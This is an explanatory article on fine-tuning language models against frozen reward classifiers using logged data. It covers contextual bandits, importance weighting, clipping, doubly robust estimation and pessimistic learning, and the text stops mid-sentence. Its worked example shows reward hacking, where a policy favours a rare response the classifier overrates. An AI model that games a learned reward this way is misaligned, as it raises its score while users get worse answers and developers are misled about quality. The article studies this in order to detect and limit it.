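# Optimising language models against learned reward classifiers on logged data

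## A language model, a log and a fixed classifier

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers fine-tune the model for a particular use by adjusting its parameters with further training. One common kind of fine-tuning trains the model to score higher on a reward classifier, a separate model that developers have already trained on labelled responses to predict approval, safety or some other quality, and whose parameters now stay fixed. The prompts and responses for this work often come from a log, a fixed set of records that an earlier system produced.

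The method is attractive because anyone who runs a chatbot or a translation service can collect logs at little cost. It has two risks that are easy to confuse, but solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other. The log may contain too few responses like those a new model would write to estimate the score that model would get. The score may also stop tracking quality once the new model writes text unlike the classifier's training data.

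### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

Statisticians call this setting a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them pulls one arm, sees what it pays, and never learns what the others would have paid. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information, the context, before choosing. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in these terms. The prompt is the context, a complete response is an arm, and only the response that the model wrote receives a reward.

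In this view, a language model is a policy π, a rule that gives each response y a probability π(y|x) for each prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. The bandit view treats the finished response as a single action and ignores these steps. This loses information, since one score for a whole response cannot show which sentence was responsible for it. But there are no intermediate states or delayed consequences to track, and any classifier that scores a complete text can serve as the reward. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses classifiers in this way.

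Conversations fit this setup less well, because a reply changes what the user writes next. One way to handle this is to include the earlier turns in the context. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each conversation a single reward at its end.

There is some evidence that such a crude simplification can work. Xie and colleagues trained three small models, of roughly half a billion to one billion parameters, on one response per prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the share of test problems that the models solved at the first attempt rose by between 0.44 and 0.60. On MATH, a harder set, the gains ranged from 0 to 0.18. The GSM8K results probably overstate how well the method works, because all three models started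 at 0.02 or below and part of the gain may come from learning to write answers in a form the checker accepts. The reward in these experiments was also much more reliable than a learned classifier's score, because it came from checking the answers.

Learning from a log is harder than ordinary supervised learning because most of the feedback is missing. Supervised data include the correct answer, so a developer can grade any prediction. A log holds a prompt, the one response the user saw, perhaps that user's reaction and, in a well-kept log, the propensity, which is the probability that the logging policy (the system that wrote the response, denoted π0) chose that response. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call such data both biased and incomplete, because responses that π0 chose often are over-represented and those it never gave have no feedback. For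 text, almost every possible output goes unseen. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, count 30,000 to the power of 100 possible outputs for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, and the user rates only one of them. Importance weighting, the standard correction for the bias, divides by the propensities, so they are worth recording.

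### How the classifier learns

A label can be a user's thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response, a paid annotator's score for it from one to five, or a paid annotator's choice of the better of two responses. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training on comparisons is the common practice.

With yes/no labels, the method is plain classification. The classifier outputs a number r̂ between 0 and 1 for each prompt and response. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log r̂ when the label is yes and −log(1 − r̂) when it is no. A confident wrong score produces a large loss. If 60% of users approve of a response, the average loss is lowest at r̂ = 0.6, so with enough data on a response, the score approaches its approval rate.

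Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with heart-emoji reactions to the company's chatbot. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, replaced its output layer with a classification layer, and trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team over-sampled those until they made up 10% of the training set. If the other examples were a random draw from the messages without a heart, the over-sampling multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of roughly 0.9%, although the ranking of responses is unchanged. The label 0 is also imprecise, because it covers users who disliked a response along with the far larger number who never react to anything. Han and colleagues found that their classifier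 sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

For pairwise labels developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what it assumes here. Each response has a fixed underlying utility. An annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response comes out higher, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. It follows that

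P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)])).

Training again lowers a cross-entropy loss, this time for predicting which response won. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 imply the same 73% preference as scores of 1 and 0. The data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, and a high score does not mean that a response is good in absolute terms. Lambert notes that the labels are relative too, since the winner of a comparison only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

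A response in a preference dataset is also typically compared only once. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models were each compared more than 26,000 times on average. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so the classifier has to generalise from features that responses share, and its score for an unusual response is an extrapolation.

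Comparisons may not deserve their popularity. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had people judge translations using both five-point ratings and comparisons, and found that the ratings, once standardised, were more reliable and easier to learn from. The later survey by Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence gives the agreement between raters as 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This evidence comes from only one task, though, and translations may be easier to grade in isolation than chat.

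A frozen classifier's parameters stay constant while the policy trains. The alternative is to keep updating the classifier with new labels. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a loop that pauses training every few hundred steps, samples responses from the current policy, gets new grades for them from a stronger "expert" model, and updates the reward model before training resumes. Repeated labelling gets expensive with human graders. Lambert puts the price of a small contract for preference data at around $500,000. A frozen classifier needs no more labels, but any mistakes it had when it was frozen remain throughout training.

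### Three arrangements

There are three ways to combine logs and classifiers, and papers may use the same language of rewards and offline data to describe any of them.

With recorded feedback, the log contains real reactions, and the developer trains the policy on them directly, without a classifier. Swaminathan and Joachims study this setting, with examples from search engines and advertising, where the feedback is a click. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence explain that operators of language systems store the reactions and train later, instead of updating the live system, because some users are hostile and some feedback is misleading. They cite the chatbot Tay as a warning. These reactions are noisy, and they are also scarce. At Meta's rate, a million logged messages yield about a thousand hearts.

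A rescored log combines old text with new scores. Baheti and colleagues ran classifiers over existing datasets and used the outputs as rewards, adding together the outputs of four or more classifiers in one task. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled conversations from a logging policy, scored each of them once, and trained on the result. Rescoring gives every entry a score without needing user feedback, but the scores come from a classifier rather than from users. Propensities may also be missing. Where a dataset's text did not come from a known model, Baheti and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to imitate the text, then used that model's probabilities in place of the missing propensities.

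In the remaining arrangement, fresh sampling, the policy generates new responses throughout training and the classifier scores them. Most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of fine-tuning chat models, works like this. The log affects training only through the classifier's parameters and perhaps the choice of prompts. Han and colleagues also used fresh sampling, although their project began with a production log. They drew four responses at a time from the model and used the best-scoring one for the update.

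Researchers have long had mixed views on training a classifier on a log and then optimising against it. Swaminathan and Joachims decided against this approach in 2015 because earlier work had found that it generalises poorly. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence were more hopeful in 2020 because a learned reward can supply feedback on outputs that no user rated, but they acknowledged that nobody had yet measured the bias it might introduce. Their best evidence was the 2018 translation experiment, in which a reward model trained on ratings of only 800 translations improved the system by more than one point of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

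Even though the classifier can score new text, people usually train on logged text to save compute. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the plain policy gradient needs responses from the current policy, so every update requires new ones and a reward model to score them. A single round of fresh sampling with a 70-billion-parameter model took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 H100 processors. Baheti and colleagues give stability as another reason. PPO, the most popular algorithm for RLHF, is sensitive to its settings and can collapse into repetitive output, whereas training on a fixed dataset is close to ordinary fine-tuning with weighted examples.

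There is also a reason to stay close to text that people have seen. Lambert reports a working assumption among developers that preference data work best when they come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns, though he says the need for this is not well documented. By the same reasoning, a classifier's scores are most trustworthy on text that resembles its labelled examples, which a log can supply. This only helps keep the scores reliable during training. The fine-tuned model writes its own responses, which can differ from the text in the log.

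### True value and classifier value

Let r(x, y) be the true quality of response y to prompt x; with yes/no feedback, it is the share of users who would approve. The true value of a policy is the average quality of what it writes, and the classifier value is the average score:

V(π) = E[r(x, y)] and V̂(π) = E[r̂(x, y)],

where x comes from the stream of prompts and y from π(·|x). Subtracting one from the other gives V̂(π) − V(π) = E[r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)], which is the classifier's average error weighted by the policy's own probabilities. One frozen classifier can thus be nearly exact for one policy and badly wrong for another.

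A case with one prompt and three possible responses makes this concrete.

| Response | Logging probability π0 | True approval r | Classifier score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The logging policy's true value is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.525. Its classifier value is 0.5335, so the average score and average approval on logged traffic would differ by less than 0.01. A policy that always answers b has a true value of 0.6, the best available, and a classifier value of 0.6. A policy that always answers c has a true value of 0.1 and a classifier value of 0.95. Moving from π0 to that policy would be reward hacking, which is optimisation that raises V̂ while V falls.

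The size of the scores matters here as well as their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. That is enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but not for comparing policies that mix answers. If the classifier had given c a score of 0.61 instead of 0.95, the ranking would be the same, but the classifier value of a policy that splits evenly between a and c would drop from 0.725, which is above the all-b policy, to 0.555, which is below it.

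The large error on c can survive training because c is so rare. The average cross-entropy loss over the logging policy's traffic would be 0.684 with perfect scores, and 0.707 if c were scored 0.95 instead of 0.1. A small bias elsewhere in the data could easily outweigh this difference, for instance if c shares a cheerful tone with responses that users liked on other prompts.

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries for this prompt. On average, 700 are a, with 350 approvals; 290 are b, with 174; and 10 are c, with one. A developer who trains on the recorded feedback has evidence that c is bad, but only from ten users. A log of 100 entries would have a 37% chance of containing no c at all. If the classifier rescores the log, the same ten entries get the highest score in the dataset. If the developer samples fresh responses, starting from π0, c appears about once in a hundred responses and scores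 0.95 each time. Every update that raises its probability makes it appear more often.

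## Importance weighting as a way to evaluate a new policy from an old log

In the three-response example, the logging policy wrote a 70% of the time, b 29% and c 1%. The average of the logged approvals doesn't show how a policy that always answers b would do, because most of them concern a. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each logged response according to how much more or less often the new policy would write it than the logging policy did. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey, by giving each young respondent more weight.

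### The identity and its conditions

The importance weight of a response is w(x, y) = π(y|x) / π0(y|x), the new policy's probability of the response divided by its propensity. For one prompt, the new policy's value is a sum over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by the propensity leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) = Σ π0(y|x) · w(x, y) · r(x, y).

The right-hand side is an average over what the logging policy writes, and a log is a sample of exactly that. Averaging over prompts as well gives V(π) = E[w(x, y) r(x, y)], where y now comes from π0. The estimate replaces this expectation with the mean over the n log entries, with rᵢ for the feedback on entry i:

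V_IPS = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ.

Every term has expectation V(π), so the mean of the terms does too, whatever the size of the log. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity scoring. They call its estimate unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many logs of the same kind. A developer usually has one log, and the estimate from it can still be far off.

The proof divides by π0(y|x), so the logging policy must give some probability to every response the new policy might write, a condition called full support. Responses outside the support add nothing to the estimate, which then falls short, on average, by their share of the new policy's value. Collecting more entries doesn't correct this, and Swaminathan and Joachims note that it is easy to construct cases where a policy learned from such a log stays suboptimal however large the log grows. A language model that samples from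 its full distribution gives every response a positive probability, so in principle the condition holds. But many deployed systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, which gives most responses zero probability.

The propensities must also reflect the sampling settings used when the system wrote the response. Recomputing them later is risky because two supposedly identical policies can assign different probabilities. *PipelineRL* (2025), which describes a system for training language models, lists quantisation (storing parameters at lower precision) and differences between generation and training software among the causes.

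Importance weighting also requires that nothing hidden influences both which response a user gets and how the user judges it. A logging policy that draws responses at random meets this condition, but a log in which users pick their own model doesn't. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) explains why. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate them more generously, so the model's logged ratings partly reflect who its users are. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a randomised experiment, combined with replaying each model on stored prompts, is enough to recover the models' true values, assuming, among other things, that each response depends only on the stored inputs and the model's own randomness. The large log then only reduces the estimation error.

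For a rescored log, the same proof holds with r̂ in place of r, so the estimate is unbiased for the classifier value V̂(π). The weights correct how often each response appears in the average, but not errors in its score.

### What 1,000 entries can show

For the policy that always answers b, each logged b has weight 1/0.29 = 3.45 and every other entry has weight zero. If a log of 1,000 entries contains 174 approved b's, the estimate is 174 × 3.45 / 1,000 = 0.60, which is correct. The variance of one term is E[w²r²] − V². With yes/no feedback r² equals r, so the variance is 3.45 × 0.6 − 0.36 = 1.71, and the standard error of the mean is √(1.71/1,000), about 0.04. The gain over the logging policy's 0.525 is about two standard errors, which is borderline for a comparison of just three responses.

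For the policy that always answers c, the weight is 100 and the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the true value. Each approved c adds 0.1 to the estimate, and the log contains one approved c on average. The estimate is zero in 37% of logs and at least twice the true value in 26%. The estimate is still accurate enough to tell that c is worse than b.

A log of 100 entries gives a much worse estimate. 37% of such logs contain no c, and most of the others contain c only where the user disliked it, so the estimate is zero in about 90% of cases. In the rest it is 1 or more, because a single approved c contributes 100/100. The average over all logs is 0.1, as the proof shows, but no single log gives an estimate close to that.

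If the classifier rescores the 1,000-entry log, the weighted estimate for "always c" is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.30. With 100,000 entries, the standard error falls to 0.03 but the estimate stays at 0.95, so more data only adds confidence in the wrong answer. A developer who only wants the classifier value can sample the new policy and score its outputs instead of using weights, with a standard error below 0.02 for 1,000 samples. With feedback from real users, the only alternative to weighting is often to deploy the new policy.

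### Why long text makes this worse

The weight of a whole response is the product of its per-token probability ratios, so small differences compound. If the new policy gives each token of a 200-token response 1.05 times the probability that the logging policy gave it, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

Ratios usually vary around 1 instead of all leaning the same way, but this is not enough to save the estimate. Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, independently of the other tokens. Its mean under the logging policy has to be −s²/2, because weights must average 1. The second moment of one ratio is then exp(s²), and that of the weight of a T-token response is

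E[w²] = exp(Ts²).

For 200 tokens, this is about 7 when s = 0.1 and about 66 million when s = 0.3. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training from responses that an older model wrote, likewise says that plain weighting of whole responses is impractical because of exponential growth with length.

The second moment translates into an effective sample size, the number of unweighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted log. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use the standard formula,

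ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single entry dominates. They also give the approximation behind its name: if weights and outcomes are only weakly correlated, the variance of the weighted mean is that of a single sample divided by the ESS. In a large log, the ESS is about n / E[w²]. The 1,000 entries of the running example are worth 290 for "always b" and 10 for "always c", simply the number of times each response appears. For 200-token responses they are worth about 135 when s is 0.1. When s is 0.3, it would take 66 million entries to match one sample from the new policy. The quantity E[w²] is also the average of π/π0 under the new policy, the coverage coefficient C, which matters again in the guarantees for learning.

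Real token ratios probably reduce the effective share of the sample more than the normal model predicts. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures these ratios during the training of small Qwen3 models, where the policy moves away from the copy that generates its data. When the average log-ratio reached −0.15, the effective share of the tokens fell below one half, while the normal formula predicts 74%. Later in training, 11% of tokens had ratios below 0.5, against a predicted 28%, so most tokens hardly changed and a few changed a great deal. These figures are for single tokens. If each token in a 200-token response independently halved the effective share, the share for whole responses would be 1 in 2²⁰⁰.

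Huang and colleagues computed the ESS for whole responses while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using text from copies of the model up to ten updates old. Even though they had capped the weights, the effective share declined and then collapsed, after which accuracy dropped sharply. A production log typically comes from a system much further from the new policy than ten updates.

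A high ESS can also be misleading, because the formula only uses weights that occur in the log. For example, a policy that answers c half the time and otherwise behaves like π0 has weights of 0.5 for a and b and 50.5 for c, so 100 entries are worth about four. But in the 37% of logs without any c, all the weights are equal and the formula returns 100. The average weight reveals the problem here, since it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1. The same happens with long text at s = 0.3. Half of the new policy's responses have a weight above 8,000, and the logging policy produces such responses only about once in 90,000 entries. An ordinary log contains none of them, and nearly all its weights are close to zero.

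### Clipping, smoothing and self-normalisation

Most remedies reduce variance but introduce some bias. The table shows each remedy's expected estimate and standard error for the running example, assuming a log of 1,000 entries with user feedback. The true values are 0.60 and 0.10.

| Estimator | Always b | Always c |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| Weights clipped at 10 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
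| Self-normalised | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.28 |
| b and c pooled as similar | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit M with M. On average, the estimate then omits the reward multiplied by the part of the weight that was cut off. When rewards are positive, clipping can only lower the estimate, and it does so most for policies that favour responses rare in the log. This is useful for rescored logs because it can keep a classifier mistake on a rare response from deciding which policy ranks first. With weights clipped at 10, the classifier value of "always c", the policy that exploits the classifier's worst mistake, is 0.095 instead of 0.95, and the policy no longer ranks first. But clipping would lower the estimate just as much if the rare response were excellent.

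The direction of the bias depends on how the developer codes the feedback. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if the feedback is recorded as positive losses, a policy that avoids everything in the log gets a perfect estimated loss of zero. They therefore rescale losses to run from −1 to 0. As a rule of thumb, they set the limit M to the largest propensity in the log divided by the smallest, which is 70 in the example. For long text, this ratio would be so large that the limit would have no effect.

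*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) lists several gentler ways to shrink large weights, such as adding a constant to each propensity or raising it to a power below one, and proposes a new one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the new method replaces each term wr with log(1 + λwr)/λ, which is close to wr when λwr is small and grows slowly after that. With λ = 0.05, an approved c counts as 36 instead of 100, and an approved b counts as 3.2 instead of 3.45. The paper proves that the variance of the estimate is at most 1/(λn), however large the weights get. The bias is again towards lower values, and a smaller λ reduces it but increases the variance.

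Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V_SN = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it can never exceed the highest of them, whereas plain weighting can return an approval rate of 200%. For "always b", it is the approval rate among logged b's, and the standard error drops from 0.04 to 0.03. The estimate is biased because it divides one random quantity by another. A larger log removes this bias only if the effective sample size grows too. If one long response has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that response's reward. If no logged response has any weight, as for "always c" in a log without c, the estimate is zero divided by zero.

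Other remedies change the weights specifically for long text. One weights each token by its own ratio and ignores the rest of the response, which biases the training update, as *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) acknowledges. Another, mentioned in VESPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which would turn the weight of 17,000 above into 1.05. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, choosing the largest α that reaches a target effective sample size. After normalisation, these weights are exactly right for a policy partway between the old one and the new. Under the normal model with 200 tokens and s = 0.3, an effective sample size of half the actual one requires an α of about 0.2, so the estimate describes a policy only a fifth of the way from the old one to the one the developer wants to evaluate.

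### Using real feedback to correct the classifier

The doubly robust estimate combines the two sources of information. It starts from the classifier value, which the developer gets by scoring N fresh responses from the new policy, and adds a weighted average of the classifier's errors on the log:

V_DR = (1/N) Σ r̂(new responses) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ).

The sum is an unbiased estimate of V(π) if either the weights or the classifier is correct. If the weights are correct, the second term has expectation V(π) − V̂(π), which is the classifier's error on the new policy. If the classifier is correct, the errors average to zero with any weights, so the second term adds no bias. When both are wrong, the bias is the average, over the logging policy's responses, of the error in the weight times the classifier's error.

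For "always c", the first term is 0.95 and the second averages −0.85, so the total is 0.10, which is correct. Without the weights, the total would be 0.9415, because c is so rare that the average error over the log is only −0.0085. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows more generally that an unweighted correction fails unless the classifier errs by the same amount on both policies' text.

The correction needs real feedback. On a rescored log, rᵢ and r̂ᵢ are equal, so the second term is zero and the estimate is V̂. The correction should also use entries that the classifier did not train on, because a classifier that has memorised its labels makes few errors on those entries.

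A good classifier lowers the variance of the doubly robust estimate because its errors are smaller than the rewards, but a bad one raises it. For "always c", the standard error nearly triples from 0.10 to 0.28. Clipping the weights pulls the doubly robust estimate towards the classifier's score, rather than towards zero as in plain weighting, so the estimate can stay too high if the classifier's scores are too high. With a limit of 10, the correction for "always c" shrinks to −0.085 and the estimate is 0.865. If the log contains no c, there is no correction and the estimate is the classifier's score of 0.95. Xiang and colleagues saw this problem in a simulation with 1,000 labelled entries. When the two policies overlapped little, most weights were almost zero, the correction became negligible, and both plain weighting and the doubly robust estimate did poorly.

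Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested these estimates on machine translation. An older system translated 10,000 sentences, sampling its outputs according to their probabilities. From this log, the team estimated the BLEU score of a better system and compared it with the real score. The self-normalised estimate was 4.0 points too high on transcripts of TED talks and 7.8 points too low on news. The doubly robust estimate was 8.0 points too high on the talks and 6.6 too high on news, though on news a variant that tuned the size of the correction came within a point. These figures give little support for the paper's conclusion that this kind of evaluation is applicable to translation, because the two systems were less than three points apart and most of the errors were larger than that. The self-normalised estimates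 also varied by less than a point across five repetitions, so a developer could not have recognised the error from their spread.

### Pooling similar sentences

In the bandit view, two responses that differ by a comma are separate actions, so plain importance weighting can't use feedback on one to evaluate the other. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by sharing feedback between similar sentences. Its policy picks one of many prompts for a frozen language model, which then writes the sentence the user reacts to.

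A kernel measures how similar two sentences are. Its value is large when their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are close, and falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth. The weight of a logged sentence is the new policy's probability of writing something near it, divided by the logging policy's probability of doing so. To find the denominator, one can sample many sentences from the logging policy and average their kernel values, or train a small model to predict that average. The method uses these weights to estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction to change the policy's parameters to increase its value. The support condition is also easier to satisfy, because the logging policy only needs to have been able to write something similar to what the new policy might write.

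The bias comes mainly from differences in reward between sentences that the kernel treats as neighbours. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that a wider bandwidth lowers the variance and that a narrower one keeps this bias small. The last row of the table shows an example of large bias. If b and c have similar embeddings, the pooled weight for "always c" is 1/0.30 instead of 100. The estimate is then 0.58 with a small standard error, but it is almost six times too high because pooling credits b's approvals to c.

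In simulations with 1,000 candidate prompts, the kernel method learned a better policy from 500 log entries than any competing method did from 8,000. But the simulated reward was a linear function of the sentence's embedding plus noise, so similar sentences had similar rewards by design. A more realistic experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model to write film descriptions, with 1,000 keywords as candidate prompts and 50,000 log entries. Averaged over 25 runs, the kernel method's improvement over descriptions written without a keyword was about five times that of the other methods. A classifier trained on film ratings provided the reward and also scored the final result. The experiment therefore supports the kernel method as a way to raise the classifier's score, but real readers might have judged the descriptions differently.

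Xiang and colleagues apply a similar idea to evaluation. They weight the labelled log entries so that the reweighted embeddings are as close as possible to those of fresh responses from the new policy, then use these weights in the correction term of the doubly robust formula. Their method needs no probabilities from either model, and it had the lowest error in the simulation with little overlap. But it can only correct the classifier on responses similar to labelled entries in the log. If the new policy always answers c and the log has no c, the nearest entries are a's and b's, on which the classifier is accurate, so the estimate stays close to 0.95.

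### Logs without usable propensities

Text that people wrote has no recorded propensity, and vendors often don't disclose the propensities of commercial models. The usual substitute is an imitation model like the one that Baheti and colleagues trained. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use one in a doubly robust estimate of how often annotators would prefer the new policy's responses. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if either the imitation model or the preference model is correct. But errors in the imitation model multiply across tokens. If it understates each token's probability by 1%, the weight of a 200-token response is about seven times too large. Xu and colleagues also clip the ratios in practice, which weakens the protection that correct propensities would give against a wrong preference model.

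Importance weighting is harder still when a log combines data from several systems, because the propensities are then a mixture in unknown proportions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids importance ratios here by training a model to simulate what would happen under the new policy. The estimate then depends on the simulator's accuracy on behaviour that the log may not contain.

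Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the logged response has propensity 1 and every other response has propensity 0. These propensities are known but useless. In the running example, a greedy logging policy would have written response a every time, and the log would contain no data on b or c. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler studied this case because commercial translation services prefer to show users only their best guess. They set every propensity to 1 and trained the policy to maximise (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

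If all rewards are positive, a policy maximises this objective by giving every logged output probability 1, including the bad ones. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that ordinary propensity weighting has the same flaw. Self-normalisation removes the incentive to reproduce poor outputs, because they lower the average. But a policy can then reach the maximum by giving some probability to one logged output with the highest reward and none to those with lower rewards, even if their rewards are nearly as high. The doubly robust estimate adds a reward model that scores outputs outside the log, which gives the policy an incentive to make good unlogged outputs more likely.

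The experiments matched this analysis. On the TED talks, where the starting system scored 22.8 BLEU, training with self-normalisation alone added 0.7 points. Adding the reward model raised the gain to 1.4, and tuning the strength of its correction raised it to 2.0. A system trained on full reference translations gained 2.8. On news, the best gain from the log was 1.1. Randomly sampled logs gave similar results, and Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable. They explain that the same phrase occurs in many sentences and is translated differently depending on its surroundings, so the variety of inputs provides the exploration.

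That explanation fits their system better than a modern language model. The translation system had only 12 or 14 adjustable features, which every sentence shared, and its feedback was a noiseless score computed from reference translations. They also used reference translations to decide when to stop training, which a developer with only a log couldn't do. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler left the extension to neural networks as an open question, partly because normalising over a whole log takes too much memory. Even where training from a greedy log works, the log can't provide an unbiased estimate of the result's quality. The translation experiments therefore assumed that the operator could divert a small fraction of traffic to random sampling and keep those entries for evaluation.

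## What the offline bandit guarantees say

The estimates so far were for a policy chosen in advance. Training instead searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate. Even if each policy's estimate is unbiased, the highest one can be badly wrong.

Suppose that c in the running example stands for 100 different bad responses, each with a propensity of 0.0001 and an approval rate of 0.1. In 63% of logs with 1,000 entries, at least one of these responses is approved. That approval has a weight of 10,000, so the policy that always gives this response gets an estimate of at least 10, compared with about 0.60 for "always b", and the search picks it. The mistake is more likely with 10,000 entries, because about ten of the rare responses are then approved and each approval still adds 1 to an estimate, so the search almost always picks a bad response. The mistake becomes uncommon only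 at around 100,000 entries. Self-normalisation doesn't help with the small log, because a response that appears once and is approved has an estimated approval rate of 100%.

Swaminathan and Joachims point out that estimates of policies' values differ greatly in variance, so the highest is often a chance overestimate for a policy that the logged data cover poorly. They therefore compare policies by a lower confidence limit on their value, an approach now known as pessimism.

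### Counterfactual risk minimization

Their Theorem 1 provides such a limit. They state it for losses between −1 and 0, which are rewards between 0 and 1 with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, for a log of at least 16 independent entries, the following holds for all candidate policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

V(π) ≥ V_M(π) − √(18 S² A / n) − 15 M A / (n − 1).

V_M is the weighted estimate with weights clipped at M. Clipping biases the estimate downward, so the lower limit remains valid. S² is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted rewards, which is large when a few entries provide most of the estimate. A = ln(10N/δ) is the capacity term. N is a covering number, which counts the policies that remain after merging those that behave almost identically on any log of 2n entries. For a finite list of policies, N is at most the length of the list.

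The constants are large. The example has 102 policies that each always give one particular response, which is a, b or one of the 100 rare ones. With M = 10 and δ = 0.05, a log of 1,000 entries gives "always b" a lower limit of about −1.4, which is useless because an approval rate can't be negative. With 100,000 entries the limit is 0.53, just above the logging policy's 0.525.

The learning rule, counterfactual risk minimization, therefore keeps the shape of the bound and drops its constants. The last term is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. The rule picks the policy that maximises

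V_M(π) − κ √(S² / n),

where the developer sets κ and M by validation. The penalty is κ times the estimate's own standard error. Without clipping, an estimate that rests on a single entry has a standard error equal to the estimate itself, so κ = 1 cancels the lucky rare response completely. If k equally weighted entries provide the estimate, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k. "Always b" rests on about 174 approved entries and loses only 0.04.

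### Why the zero point of the reward matters

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes each policy's weighted estimate by that constant times the policy's average weight. In a particular log, that average may be far from its expected value of 1, so the search can select a policy because of its average weight rather than its rewards.

This is why positive losses favour a policy that avoids every logged response. Suppose a developer records a loss of 1 for each disapproval and 0 for each approval, and looks for the policy with the lowest estimated loss. In a log of 100 entries, "always b" has an estimated loss of about 0.4. If c is again a single response and doesn't appear in the log, "always c" gives every logged response probability zero, so its estimated loss is 0, the lowest possible. The variance penalty can't correct this because the sample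 variance is also zero.

Swaminathan and Joachims explain that with positive losses the objective becomes a lower bound on the true loss, while a cautious learner needs an upper bound. They get one by rescaling losses to between −1 and 0. For rewards, this means subtracting the lowest possible reward, so that a response missing from the log counts as the worst possible one. The problem returns if κ makes the penalty so large that every policy overlapping with the log has a negative score, because a policy that avoids the log then scores highest, at zero.

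This matters for language models because they can almost always write something that isn't in the log. A classifier trained on comparisons also gives scores with an arbitrary added constant, so the developer has to choose the zero point. If the developer shifts the scores to average zero, responses missing from the log count as average rather than bad.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Pessimism has a further advantage, which Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, show with a short calculation. Let L(π) be a lower limit that holds for all candidates, π̂ the policy with the highest L, and π* the policy one hopes to match. The shortfall of π̂ is

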